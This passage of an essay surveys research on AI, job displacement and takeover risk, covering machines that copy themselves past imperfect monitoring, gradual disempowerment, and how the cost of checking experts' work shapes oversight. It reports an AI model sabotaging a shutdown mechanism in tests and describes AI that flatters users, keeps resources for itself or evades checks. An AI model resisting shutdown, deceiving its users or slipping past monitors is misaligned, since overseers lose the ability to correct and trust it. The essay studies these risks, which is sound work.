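Small errors get through if buyers see only a noisy signal of how many copies a machine makes. Suppose the signal can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with larger mistakes steadily rarer than smaller ones. A normal machine makes one copy, so a signal above 1.1 reveals a fault. Suppose also that firms scrap the copies of any machine they detect this way. A machine that makes 1.05 copies is detected one time in eight, so it leaves 0.92 copies on average and its line dies out. A machine that makes 1.01 copies is detected only once in 200 times. It leaves 1.005 copies on average, and after 1,000 generations its line is about 140 times as large.

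More accurate monitoring catches smaller errors, but some errors will always be small enough that the advantage in copying outweighs the risk of detection. Ely and Szentes prove that unless monitoring is perfect, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing. Firms control the electricity throughout, but each responds only to prices, and nobody acts for the economy as a whole.

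Machines that serve only themselves become common because they leave more copies, though no designer wanted them and none of them needs a plan. This partly answers the point that being able to do something does not give an AI a motive to do it.

However, the theorem makes the strong assumptions that people can never rewrite the software and that every machine passes on its own version. Real developers often replace their models, and they can check a copied program against the original, which would reveal any error, however small its effect. The argument is more worrying for AI systems that train other AI systems, because there may be no correct original to check against. The theorem also gives no timescale. If a generation took a year, the machine in the invented case would need a thousand years to multiply 140-fold.

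### How much extinction risk could growth justify?

Jones asks how long people should use AI if it raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent a year but each year of use brings a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies. He made up the 1 per cent to illustrate the trade-off.

The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. Jones takes the value of a year of life in the United States to be about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. Using the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

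value of a year of life / a year's consumption < growth rate / yearly risk

The right-hand side is 10 and the left-hand side starts at 6, so people should start using the AI. As they get richer, further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left-hand side rises. They should stop using the AI when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If it is higher than 1, wellbeing has an upper limit.

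| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, the right-hand side would be 5, and people should not use the AI at all, even with a risk aversion of 1.

In the futures Growiec and Prettner compare, growth continues much as before if AI never becomes able to replace everyone, and is somewhat faster if it does but people stay in charge. Growth explodes only if AI takes over, and whether people benefit then depends on the AI's goals. An AI system whose goals didn't include people's welfare could kill them by using up the resources they need. One whose goal covered most of what people consume might still neglect something essential that nobody had included, such as fresh water. The side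 effects of growth might also build up until they became deadly. In a simple version of this last case, raising growth from 5 to 30 per cent a year cuts humanity's expected lifespan by about 60 per cent.

They then calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction that would be acceptable in return for a permanent rise in growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, if benefits count for 3 per cent less with each year of delay. The limit is 45 per cent at a risk aversion of 1, but only 0.28 per cent at 1.5 and about 0.001 per cent at 2. Even faster growth does little to raise the limit once wellbeing has a ceiling. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the limit is 0.11 per cent for growth of 5 per cent a year and 0.30 per cent for growth of 40 per cent.

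These limits are much stricter than Jones's results, largely because people in Growiec and Prettner's model have so little left to gain from growth. Their figures imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the level at which life would have no value. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people would already have more than 99.5 per cent of the greatest possible wellbeing, so no amount of growth could justify even a 0.5 per cent chance of extinction. Jones instead starts from estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. By his figures, Americans have six-sevenths of the maximum at a risk aversion of 2. His starting point is better grounded, so a limit of a few per cent is more credible than one of 0.28 per cent.

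Longer lives could justify much larger risks. In later slides, Jones (2025) finds that even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept an extinction risk of about 25 per cent if AI halved death rates. He reasons that people care only about their total risk of dying, whether from cancer or AI. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, because it also prevents all future generations, should accept a smaller risk.

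### Policies that change

Accounting for misaligned AI changes the case for several policies, including investment in computing, though it doesn't overturn the prediction that cheap and capable AI would displace workers. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can recover if firms build machines quickly enough, so a government that wants to protect workers has a reason to encourage that investment.

In Pinter's basic model, firms already install too much computing. When they all add more, wages rise and agents divert more. The extra diversion makes a disaster more likely, which gives agents even less reason to do useful work. Each firm ignores these effects because its own share of them is tiny. In one example, people would be best off with 14 per cent less computing than competing firms install.

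That conclusion can reverse again if there is more than one industry. Pinter considers an economy that needs both software and devices. More AI in the device industry makes devices plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises and the agents that write it return to useful work. This can outweigh any extra diversion in the device industry. In 25 of the 27 combinations of agent goals he tried, a small expansion of AI in the device industry made people better off.

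A small, equal charge on computing in both industries made people better off in all 27 examples. At least in these examples, a government that can't tell which industries have the worst-behaved agents would therefore do better with a general charge than with a charge on one industry. Growiec and colleagues want to tax capital to share out its income, whereas Pinter's charge is worthwhile even though the government returns the money, because it discourages firms from installing too much computing.

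Helping workers could also conflict with restraining AI. In Pinter's model, higher wages make useful computing less profitable, so agents divert more computing. The same effect limits the benefit of checking agents' work more carefully. If every firm checks more carefully, useful production expands and wages rise, which gives agents somewhat more reason to divert computing again. Pinter finds that a small shift of spending from new computing to checking still makes people better off, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful output.

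Including misaligned AI also changes the case for relying on competition. Rajan's hopeful scenario depends on competition between many similar AI systems, but in Ely and Szentes's economy, competition offers no protection unless buyers can see exactly how each machine works. Rules that made AI systems easier to inspect might therefore determine whether the machines kept producing anything for people, though they would do little for a displaced claims handler.

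Spending on safety has no benefit in a model where AI can't go wrong, but even a small reduction in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. He finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if he gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

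Growiec and Prettner find a far larger figure: with a risk aversion of 1, people should be willing to give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because they assume that consumption grows by 30 per cent a year, which would return people to their original standard of living in about seven years. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a society should spend before such growth begins.

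All these calculations of acceptable risk assume that everyone's consumption rises together, which displacement could prevent. Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI because extra consumption is worth more to them, but this holds only if they receive it. A claims handler who loses her job and owns no shares would face the same risk of extinction as the insurer's owners, and might get none of the extra consumption.

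## Whether displacement can become a catastrophe while AI obeys its owners

A claims handler with no job and no shares can still vote for a government that taxes the insurer that replaced her with AI. If protections like this hold, human labour could become marginal to the economy without a catastrophe. Some researchers expect these protections to weaken because nobody would need her any more, which is also why she lost her wage.

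Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed displacement among the possible routes to human extinction. One tier of their list covers the release of misaligned AI too powerful for people to stop, and the other covers hazardous social conditions, such as unsafe races between developers and "economic displacement of humans". Critch later described that last entry as a slippery slope from unemployment to extinction, with automation driving both. Critch and Krueger stressed that they were not predicting any of this. They also questioned whether it would be enough for each AI system to serve one person well, which is the subject of much of the later dispute.

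### Companies that need nobody

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells several stories about how displacement might become a catastrophe. In the first, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin trading with each other, until together they need nothing from anyone else. They retire their human staff on generous terms and sell goods so cheaply that courts, which look for harm to consumers, can't find any. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them quiet. Eventually the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

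Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up and countries that loosen their rules to attract the new companies, and the ending is the same each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is one example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. Similarly, repairing or closing one automated company would achieve little while competition pushed the others in the same direction.

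By 2024 Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually hands control to artificial general intelligence and dies out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040 (quoted by Kulveit and colleagues). This is a personal judgement, and few people who take the argument seriously would go as far.

### The argument in six steps

A story can show that an outcome is conceivable, but readers may fairly ask why its events should be expected. Kulveit and colleagues, who include Krueger, offer a general argument instead:

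1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments, and those systems broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep the systems on course partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
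4. Some systems already reward things that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect each other, so trouble in one can spread. A company that grows rich can buy political influence and use it to grow richer.
6. If several systems drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

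Kulveit and colleagues call a society's institutions "aligned" when those institutions give people what they want. This is closer to social alignment than to direct alignment, so institutions can become misaligned even if every AI system follows its instructions.

The third step is easier to accept than the sixth. A government that no longer needs its citizens has lost one reason to look after them, but it may have others, such as law, habit and officials' affection for their own families. The sixth step requires institutions to drift a long way at about the same time, without anybody managing to pull them back. The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth step, which is supposed to explain why this would happen.

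### Two degrees of disempowerment

The sixth step covers two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or get richer but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a world that looks wealthy.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the relative kind to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Indigenous artists have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors had, and some of these cultures are more expressive than ever, but they have little influence over the states that surround them. Kulveit and colleagues still think it would be an enormous loss if humanity as a whole ended up in this position, because people could no longer direct resources towards the future they wanted.

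Relative disempowerment could become absolute if something people need is in fixed supply. Suppose people's total income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, and the rest goes to AI-run companies that spend it on expanding. People's share of income falls from 100 per cent to 2 per cent. If everyone, including the companies, spends a tenth of their income on land, people can afford only 2 per cent of the land. Despite having twice the income, they may not be able to grow enough food. Films, games and conversation would probably be very cheap, because AI could provide them using little land.

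The example assumes that the companies spend the money on themselves. If they paid it out to human shareholders, people as a group would keep all the land, though a few of them might own most of it.

### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit and colleagues point out that wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for more than a century, and that consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the economy. The people who earn the wages are largely the same people who do the spending. Firms make coffee for people who can pay for it, and most people can pay because another firm needs their work.

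Governments also depend on the people they govern. They need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and cannot force everybody to comply all the time. A state has a reason to build schools if it wants a productive workforce, and to extend political rights if it wants a motivated army. Kulveit and colleagues note that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education even under autocracy, and that this helped to bring about democracy two generations later. If a ruler mistreats the population too badly, police and soldiers may refuse to fire on protesters because their own families are being mistreated too. A ruler with automated forces would not face that risk, and better surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it started.

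Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities, which limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. If AI systems can keep an ideology going by themselves, that limit no longer applies. A pattern of behaviour has already spread between AI models on a small scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody and hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some of those models, from other companies, adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

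Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to make up for the failures of another only shifts the burden. For example, if people lose their wages and the state pays them an income, the government no longer relies on them for funding, so they lose the power to make demands of it and become subject to its demands. This is a good reason to worry about how a government pays people, but not to oppose the payments themselves. Pensioners in many countries already live on public money, and they are among the voters politicians are most reluctant to offend. However, they share the electorate with workers whose taxes the state needs.

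In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulates how institutions might lose the ability to correct themselves and finds that common safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35. These figures follow from the simulation's equations, so they are not evidence about real governments.

### Oil states as a test

Several governments live on oil revenue, much as a future government might live on the profits of AI. Political scientists call them rentier states, because their money comes from selling a resource rather than from taxing work. Kulveit and colleagues use them as their main real-world example of states that depend less on their people. Citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics, and the ruler can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

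The comparison supports the milder half of the argument. Citizens of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have little say in who governs them, and their governments could manage without taxing them. But they receive free schooling and health care, and many have well-paid government jobs. If AI profits worked like oil money, the result might be relative disempowerment, in which most people lose political influence but remain comfortable.

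The same two countries also cast doubt on the idea that being needed is what protects people. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of residents and do most of the work, yet they have almost no political rights and live much worse than citizens. Rulers evidently have other reasons to treat citizens well, including kinship and the fear of revolt. Of these, only the fear of revolt would clearly weaken if machines replaced soldiers.

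Norway shows that resource money does not always ruin a state. It had been a democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it discovered a large oil field in 1969, and it is still a democracy, with generous public services. The government saves its oil revenue in a fund and normally spends only about 3 per cent of the fund's value each year. Norway's success suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place first, which is encouraging for countries that are democracies now.

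However, Norway still depends on its citizens. Most adults have jobs, taxes on the non-oil economy pay for most public spending, and citizens serve in the army. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can handle a large income its voters did not earn, but much weaker evidence about a democracy whose voters earn almost nothing. Even Qatar needs human workers and guards, although it hires many of them from abroad. Oil states are thus a weak version of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, and their outcomes vary too much to be predicted from oil revenue alone.

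### What counts as an obedient system

Christiano and another AI safety researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, objected to Critch's stories in the discussion that followed. Kosoy could not see why the stories called for anything beyond ordinary alignment research, because each company's AI seemed to be failing that company's own owners. Christiano asked how shareholders could end up with nothing if every system was working for them. He argued that an obedient automated chief executive would tell the board if it noticed farmland running out, and would work as hard to secure food for the shareholders as electricity for the factories.

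The wording of the story supports them. Critch writes that the companies' "true objectives" are opaque networks of parameters left over from training, and that the companies turn out to have been pursuing goals at odds with human survival. Those companies run on misaligned AI by the definitions used here.

Critch's reply to Christiano describes a better case. An automated chief executive at first checks its plans with the directors. The checks slow the company down, so the directors tell it to stop checking. It warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely, but they insist because rival boards have done the same. Every board would like all companies to restore the checks, but a company that did so alone would fall behind. Christiano answered that a system which keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they want is a textbook case of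 misalignment. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and thought that competition would gradually weaken it.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". Critch's directors would approve each decision, given what their rivals were doing, but not the outcome the decisions were leading to. The system is therefore directly aligned at every step, and aligning it more closely with the directors would not help. The directors are in the same position as the firms in the layoff trap, which all automate more than is good for them.

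How much harm this does depends on how much of a competitive disadvantage it is to keep people in charge. In a later debate, a defender of the gradual disempowerment argument imagined a contest between two teams of people and AI, in which only the more powerful team survives the week. One team asks its AI for as much power as possible, while the other adds the condition that its humans remain in charge. The first team wins, but its humans are no longer in charge.

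But meeting this condition may barely slow growth. An AI system can build factories just as quickly for owners who will collect the proceeds in 20 years as for nobody, and until then the owners need only enough to live on. Christiano gave Critch an example in which one group reinvests 95 per cent of its income and everyone else reinvests 99 per cent. If wealth grows in proportion to what people reinvest, the group's share of the world's wealth falls by about a third while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (Christiano's rough figure was a half.) At that rate, people who spend more on living well would not lose control of the economy to people who spend less.

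The arithmetic includes the cost of feeding the owners but not the time they spend supervising the AI. If owners can trust their systems completely, they need hardly any supervision, and Christiano's side of the argument looks right. If they are only fairly sure, they have to keep spending time on checks that a rival may be unwilling to make. The reassuring answer therefore requires AI that is reliably aligned and can be checked quickly, which is a stronger assumption than that it obeys its owners.

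### Davidson's dilemma

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson extends the objection to Kulveit and colleagues, arguing that the convincing versions of their argument either need misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in control. He therefore sees gradual disempowerment as a useful way of looking at those two risks, not as an important third one. He accepts that all humans could lose power even with aligned AI, but guesses this is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

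Davidson thinks handing decisions to AI may also be a good thing. Politicians are often selfish and badly informed, and an aligned system that drafted better laws could give people more control over their lives. Kulveit and colleagues tend to count every decision that passes from people to AI as a loss of influence, but a patient who lets a competent surgeon operate has not lost control of her health in any sense that should worry her, provided she can get a second opinion and change surgeons.

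Davidson also tried to make the best case for the other side. In this scenario, about 20 companies sell AI that doesn't aim to seize power but isn't fully honest or devoted to its users. It flatters people, plays down distant dangers and uses some of their resources for pursuits of no value to anyone. People who use it freely get ahead of those who hesitate, then adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, such as that AI deserves to inherit the world. Honest systems sell badly because they embarrass customers. Eventually, nobody can compete without AI that keeps more than 99 per cent of the resources for its own purposes and passes on a tiny benefit.

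Davidson found this more convincing than expected, but still unlikely. Society would have millions of AIs to research the flaw for years. Either they would be aligned well enough to make progress, with each improvement helping with the next, or they would be secretly sabotaging the work, in which case the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Davidson allows that a third situation might last, in which the AIs neither sabotage the research nor care about it.

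The AI in that scenario is misaligned by any reasonable definition, although it never rebels. An economist who assumed AI was obedient would overlook the scenario, as would a safety researcher who tested only for attempts to seize power.

In the other half of the dilemma, a few hundred owners and officials keep control of everything. Davidson is then right that humanity as a whole has not been disempowered, but that is little comfort to most people. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on whether "humanity" can keep its ability to shape the future when nearly all its members have lost theirs. Whether people or AI are in control makes little practical difference to the claims handler, except that human rulers can change their minds, or be overthrown, more easily than a machine that nobody can switch off.

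### Whom an institution's AI would serve

Davidson asks how the few dozen people who run the US and Chinese governments and the leading AI companies could lose power. They would have honest, superintelligent advisers, and they do not want to become irrelevant.

Kulveit objected in the discussion of the post that a president or chief executive often serves the institution more than commands it, and that a government's AI would serve the government. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors go back to about the thirteenth century. Early kings spent the money and had a large say in what these bodies collected. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how much anyone pays.

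Another commenter thought this history understated the violence. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed after each tried to rule against Parliament, and Louis XVI was executed in France. Later British monarchs gave way peacefully because they knew what had happened to the others. The equivalent would be AI systems taking a few countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to an AI takeover. The commenter is right about the bloodshed, but parliaments and ministers took the power that kings lost, so the example shows power moving from some people to others.

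Kulveit argued that somebody will have to choose whom a government's AI obeys. If it obeys the state as a whole, officials may end up approving whatever it recommends, with nobody really in charge. If it obeys the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, and citizens and other officials would fight that. Davidson asked why officials would not see the problem coming and change the AI's instructions, and why an AI loyal to the state would not protect the people the state exists to protect.

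The phrase "AI obeys its owners" doesn't specify whose orders an AI follows when it belongs to an institution. A large company is owned by thousands of shareholders, most of whom never give an order, and a state has no owner. Someone could build a system that follows an institution's procedures without answering to any particular person. Institutions can overrule their own procedures through mechanisms such as elections and shareholder votes. A law requiring AI systems to respect these mechanisms would be more useful here than making the systems more obedient to whoever is in office.

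### Could people live on their capital?

AI systems that replace workers still have owners. If the systems earn no wages, Davidson argues, all income will come from capital and go to the humans who own it. If they do earn wages, firms can make more copies until the pay barely covers the cost of running them, which leaves the systems little to save. Governments could also tax the systems' earnings. Davidson suggests a form of universal basic capital in which people would have to invest what the state gave them and could spend only the returns, so the scheme would not rely on politicians renewing it every year.

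In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2025) argues against relying on capital ownership to protect people. He grants that people might become a class of comfortable investors, and that this may be close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view. But he thinks ownership is a poor way to keep power when an economy is changing fast. His example is the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but were still overtaken by entrepreneurs. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, made the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

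Suppose a family's investments grow tenfold while the economy grows a thousandfold. The family is ten times richer, but its share of the economy has fallen by 99 per cent. Something like this happened to the aristocrats, many of whom stayed rich. Their decline is evidence that owners can lose relative influence, but not that they will starve. It also fits Davidson's forecast of power concentration, because the factory owners who overtook the aristocrats were human too.

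Ordinary savers could miss the fastest growth because they can't legally invest in it. Duvenaud replied to Davidson that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good the advice they received. But the same laws would restrict AI systems at least as much, so the people with access would gain at everyone else's expense.

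The two sides differ more sharply over whether property rights would last. Kulveit argued that these rights seem secure to people in Britain and America only because the state enforces them, and that the state would matter more once everybody lived on capital. Davidson replied that property already depends entirely on the state. Duvenaud answered persuasively that a worker who loses her savings can go on earning, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. Confiscation could therefore become much more harmful without becoming more likely.

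In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud goes further and imagines how people living on state payments might lose them. With no other way to get ahead, they would become full-time activists competing for larger payments. The resources that support one "legacy human" could instead run perhaps millions of virtual beings who seem kinder and more deserving, so supporting the human would come to look irresponsible.

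For that to happen, people with power would have to accept a moral argument against their own species, and they would save very little by acting on it. Giving eight billion people $5 a day would cost about $15 trillion a year, roughly an eighth of the world's output today. In an economy a hundred times larger, it would be about an eighth of 1 per cent. Competition for land could raise the price of food well above today's level, but even at ten times the cost, a single government or a few very rich people could pay. Extinction through neglect is therefore hard to believe as long as some humans control a reasonable share of the wealth. Political powerlessness is much easier to believe, since donors could give this much without sharing any power.

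### Would those in charge cooperate?

If competition is pushing people out, the competitors could agree to stop. The researcher Carl Shulman made this argument to Critch in 2021. The United States and its main allies, together with China, accounted for over 40 per cent of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry. They regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everybody else, and would have the motive and the means to prevent it.

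Davidson agrees that so few parties could probably reach a deal, but describes some ways they might fail. Each country would want proof that the other's AI would keep its promises, which would require one country's AI to inspect the code and training data of the other's. Neither government would allow that, in case the inspecting AI passed on secrets. Krueger adds that even when everyone gains from an agreement, no way of dividing the gains is obviously correct, so the parties can go on bargaining while the situation gets worse. He also expects some leaders to knowingly accept a bad deal that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets their AI do as it pleases.

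Leaders are most likely to cooperate against a threat that they can see coming and that would kill them, such as extinction through depleted farmland. They are less likely to cooperate against relative disempowerment, because they would live well throughout and could blame each other for whatever else went wrong. Shulman's argument is therefore a strong objection to the endings of Critch's stories, but only a weak objection to the possibility that everyone else slowly loses influence.

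Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue to support people. They admit that these limits are mostly stopgaps. Each one reduces profit, so companies have a reason to get round it, and a country that adopts them alone may fall behind others. Davidson would rather deal with the problems as they appear, since people will understand them better by then and will have AI to help. That is sensible for problems that stay reversible, but less so for the automation of police and armies, which could leave people unable to reverse anything else.

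### Would everyone else put up with it?

Nearly all the argument so far has been about owners and leaders. Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios contain no real opposition. He thinks the underlying mistake is technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society simply adjusts. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

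People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Jedlička's example is a bank run. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. He suggests that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a similar break in society, which he calls a "social singularity". Mass movements might form, and countries might split over whether to allow the technology, while the machines were still fairly limited. The process would then not be gradual, and it might reverse.

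Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protest and revolution, and explain why each would become less effective. Unions lose their leverage when employers don't need workers, and a government with automated forces can suppress a revolt without needing people who are willing to shoot. But they don't establish the order in which these changes would happen. If AI takes over office work first, many clerks and programmers could lose their jobs while people still staffed the police and the army. Those workers would have votes, free time and relatives in those forces. A democracy would probably have some years to act before resistance became hopeless, though it might spend them arguing about what to do.

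Expecting AI to displace workers can also speed up displacement. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people invest less in human skills because they expect AI to replace them. For example, students who expect AI to take over accounting choose another career, and firms that can't find accountants then have one more reason to buy AI software.

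## How each risk changes the other

Displacement can make AI harder to control. For example, students who avoid accounting because they expect AI to take it over will not be qualified to audit the software in twenty years. The two risks also affect each other because employers prefer AI that reliably does what they ask, and because people who lose their jobs may vote to restrict it.

### Why firms use AI that nobody has checked

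*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, compares two costs for every task. The cost of having AI do the task falls as computing gets cheaper. The cost of having an expert check the result falls much more slowly, if at all:

cost of checking = expert's wage × time before errors show / expert's experience

Some results take much longer to check than others. A programmer learns within seconds whether code will run, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. People first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they can check quickly. The paper's "runaway risk zone" contains the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

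An invented example shows why a firm might skip checking an AI's work. Suppose AI can write a control program for a power station for $1,000, engineers would charge $20,000, and a thorough check of the AI's program costs $15,000. An unchecked program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hiding a flaw that causes a $50 million blackout. The firm is worth only $5 million, so it can't pay for more damage than that. For simplicity, assume that programs engineers write or check have no such flaws.

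| | Expected cost to the firm | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers write the program | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| AI writes it and engineers check it | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| AI writes it and nobody checks it | $6,000 | $51,000 |

Society does best if the firm uses AI and checks it, but the firm saves $10,000 by not checking. A law requiring the firm to insure against the full $50 million would raise the cost of the unchecked program to about $51,000, so the firm would pay for the check. Catalini, Hui and Wu favour liability rules like this. They would first require standard incident reports and auditable records, because insurers can't price a risk they know nothing about. They also accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks. An AI takeover is an extreme case, because there might be no courts left to enforce liability.

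The problem grows faster than the number of AI agents if the number of people checking them stays the same. In the paper's formula,

harmful output = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share of work checked) × amount of AI work

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents, people check the work of 500 of them, and alignment is 0.8, so that a fifth of the unchecked work is harmful. The harmful output equals the work of 100 agents. If the firm expands to 4,000 agents and people can still check the work of only 500, the harmful output equals the work of 700.

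Most of that output would be ordinary bad work, such as insecure code, rather than an attempt to seize power. The link to takeover depends on how agents behave when nobody is watching. The paper cites tests by Schlatter and colleagues in 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs while working on maths problems. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 runs. The researchers mainly blamed training that rewards finishing the task, rather than an instinct for self-preservation. The tests show that an agent can resist control without a plan to take over, though not that it could keep resisting outside a test. Fewer checks would give it more chances to resist.

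### Who is left to check

Experts learn much of what they know by doing routine work when they are young. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats their experience as a stock that practice builds up and time wears away:

yearly change in experience = hands-on work + simulated practice − experience that fades

Suppose engineers lose a tenth of their experience each year and hands-on work adds 10 units a year, which keeps their total experience at 100 units. If AI takes over four-fifths of that work, practice adds only 2 units a year and the total falls towards 20. At the same wages, the $15,000 check costs about $30,000 after ten years and more than $50,000 after 21. By then the check costs more than the damage it prevents, so even a firm that had to pay for every blackout wouldn't buy it. The firm would go back to human engineers if it could find some who still knew how to write the program.

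Experts may also speed up their own replacement. When they correct an AI system's work, they create data that can train the next system to work without them. An expert who refuses to provide corrections gains little, because a competitor with similar knowledge can sell theirs instead.

The fall in young people's employment in exposed American occupations fits this account, but we can infer little from a few years of weak hiring about how many experts there will be in 2045. Firms could also replace the lost experience with simulators, as airlines do for pilots. In the example, 8 units of simulated practice a year would keep the stock at 100. It is hard to get anyone to pay for this, since a firm that trains a young engineer may lose her to a rival.

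Job losses weaken human oversight of AI mainly when they fall in a small number of occupations, such as software engineering, auditing, computer security and AI research. Most displaced workers never checked AI. If an insurer replaces 400 claims handlers, the world has no fewer people who can tell whether an AI system has dangerous goals.

Displacement may matter most in alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which AI agents gradually take over the research needed to make later systems safe. It argues that they could produce a convincing but wrong case that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of them tries to sabotage the work. One reason is that agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. If two independent reviewers each miss one flaw in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred, but two copies of the same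 AI system may miss the same one in ten.

Keeping people in research jobs doesn't guarantee better research. Human researchers make mistakes too, and there are too few of them to examine everything. It may be best to let AI do much of the work while people do enough of it themselves to stay able to judge the rest. That would still mean employing more people than the cheapest option would.

### Authority and refusal

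When software replaces a worker, it often needs the worker's permissions. A treasurer can move a company's money, and a grid operator can cut off a city's electricity. A misaligned system that already holds these permissions doesn't have to steal them. The danger depends more on which jobs AI takes over than on how many, so replacing 50 grid operators could be more dangerous than replacing 10,000 call-centre workers.

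Firms can divide authority, for example by letting AI prepare payments that a person must release. This protection takes little staff time for a few large payments a day but a lot for thousands of small ones, and a person who approves that many a day isn't really checking them.

Technicians could also limit an AI system by refusing to cooperate, much as soldiers can limit a human ruler. A system trying to take over a data centre today would need people to replace broken parts and deliver equipment, and any of them might refuse or report it. If robots did those jobs, fewer people would be able to obstruct the system.

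This protection is real but easy to overrate. People usually follow instructions that look legitimate, and an AI system with money could hire people who didn't know what they were helping with. AI will probably also replace office workers before technicians, so society may lose many of the people who would notice irregularities in the accounts while it still has technicians who could disconnect the system.

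### How better alignment can speed up displacement

The insurer in an earlier example kept its claims handlers because the software's mistakes would have cost $45,000 a year for each handler it replaced. If better alignment cut the cost of mistakes to $30,000, the software would cost $42,500 in total, less than the $50,000 wage, and the handlers would lose their jobs.

Something similar may already have happened. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, note that alignment techniques have arguably been crucial to AI's commercial success. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the answers people prefer. This helped turn models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions. Commercial success also pays for more powerful systems, so alignment work could indirectly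 raise takeover risk even as it reduces the risk from each system.

Not all alignment research has this effect. A method for detecting hidden goals might reveal that a profitable system is dangerous, and the firm would then have to stop using it. A system that refuses to falsify workers' time records may be less attractive to a dishonest employer.

Where better alignment speeds up displacement, that is still a weak reason to do less alignment work. Jobs are safe from unreliable software only because it does them badly, and a government can protect workers without exposing everyone to the software's mistakes.

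### Could unrest over jobs win a ban?

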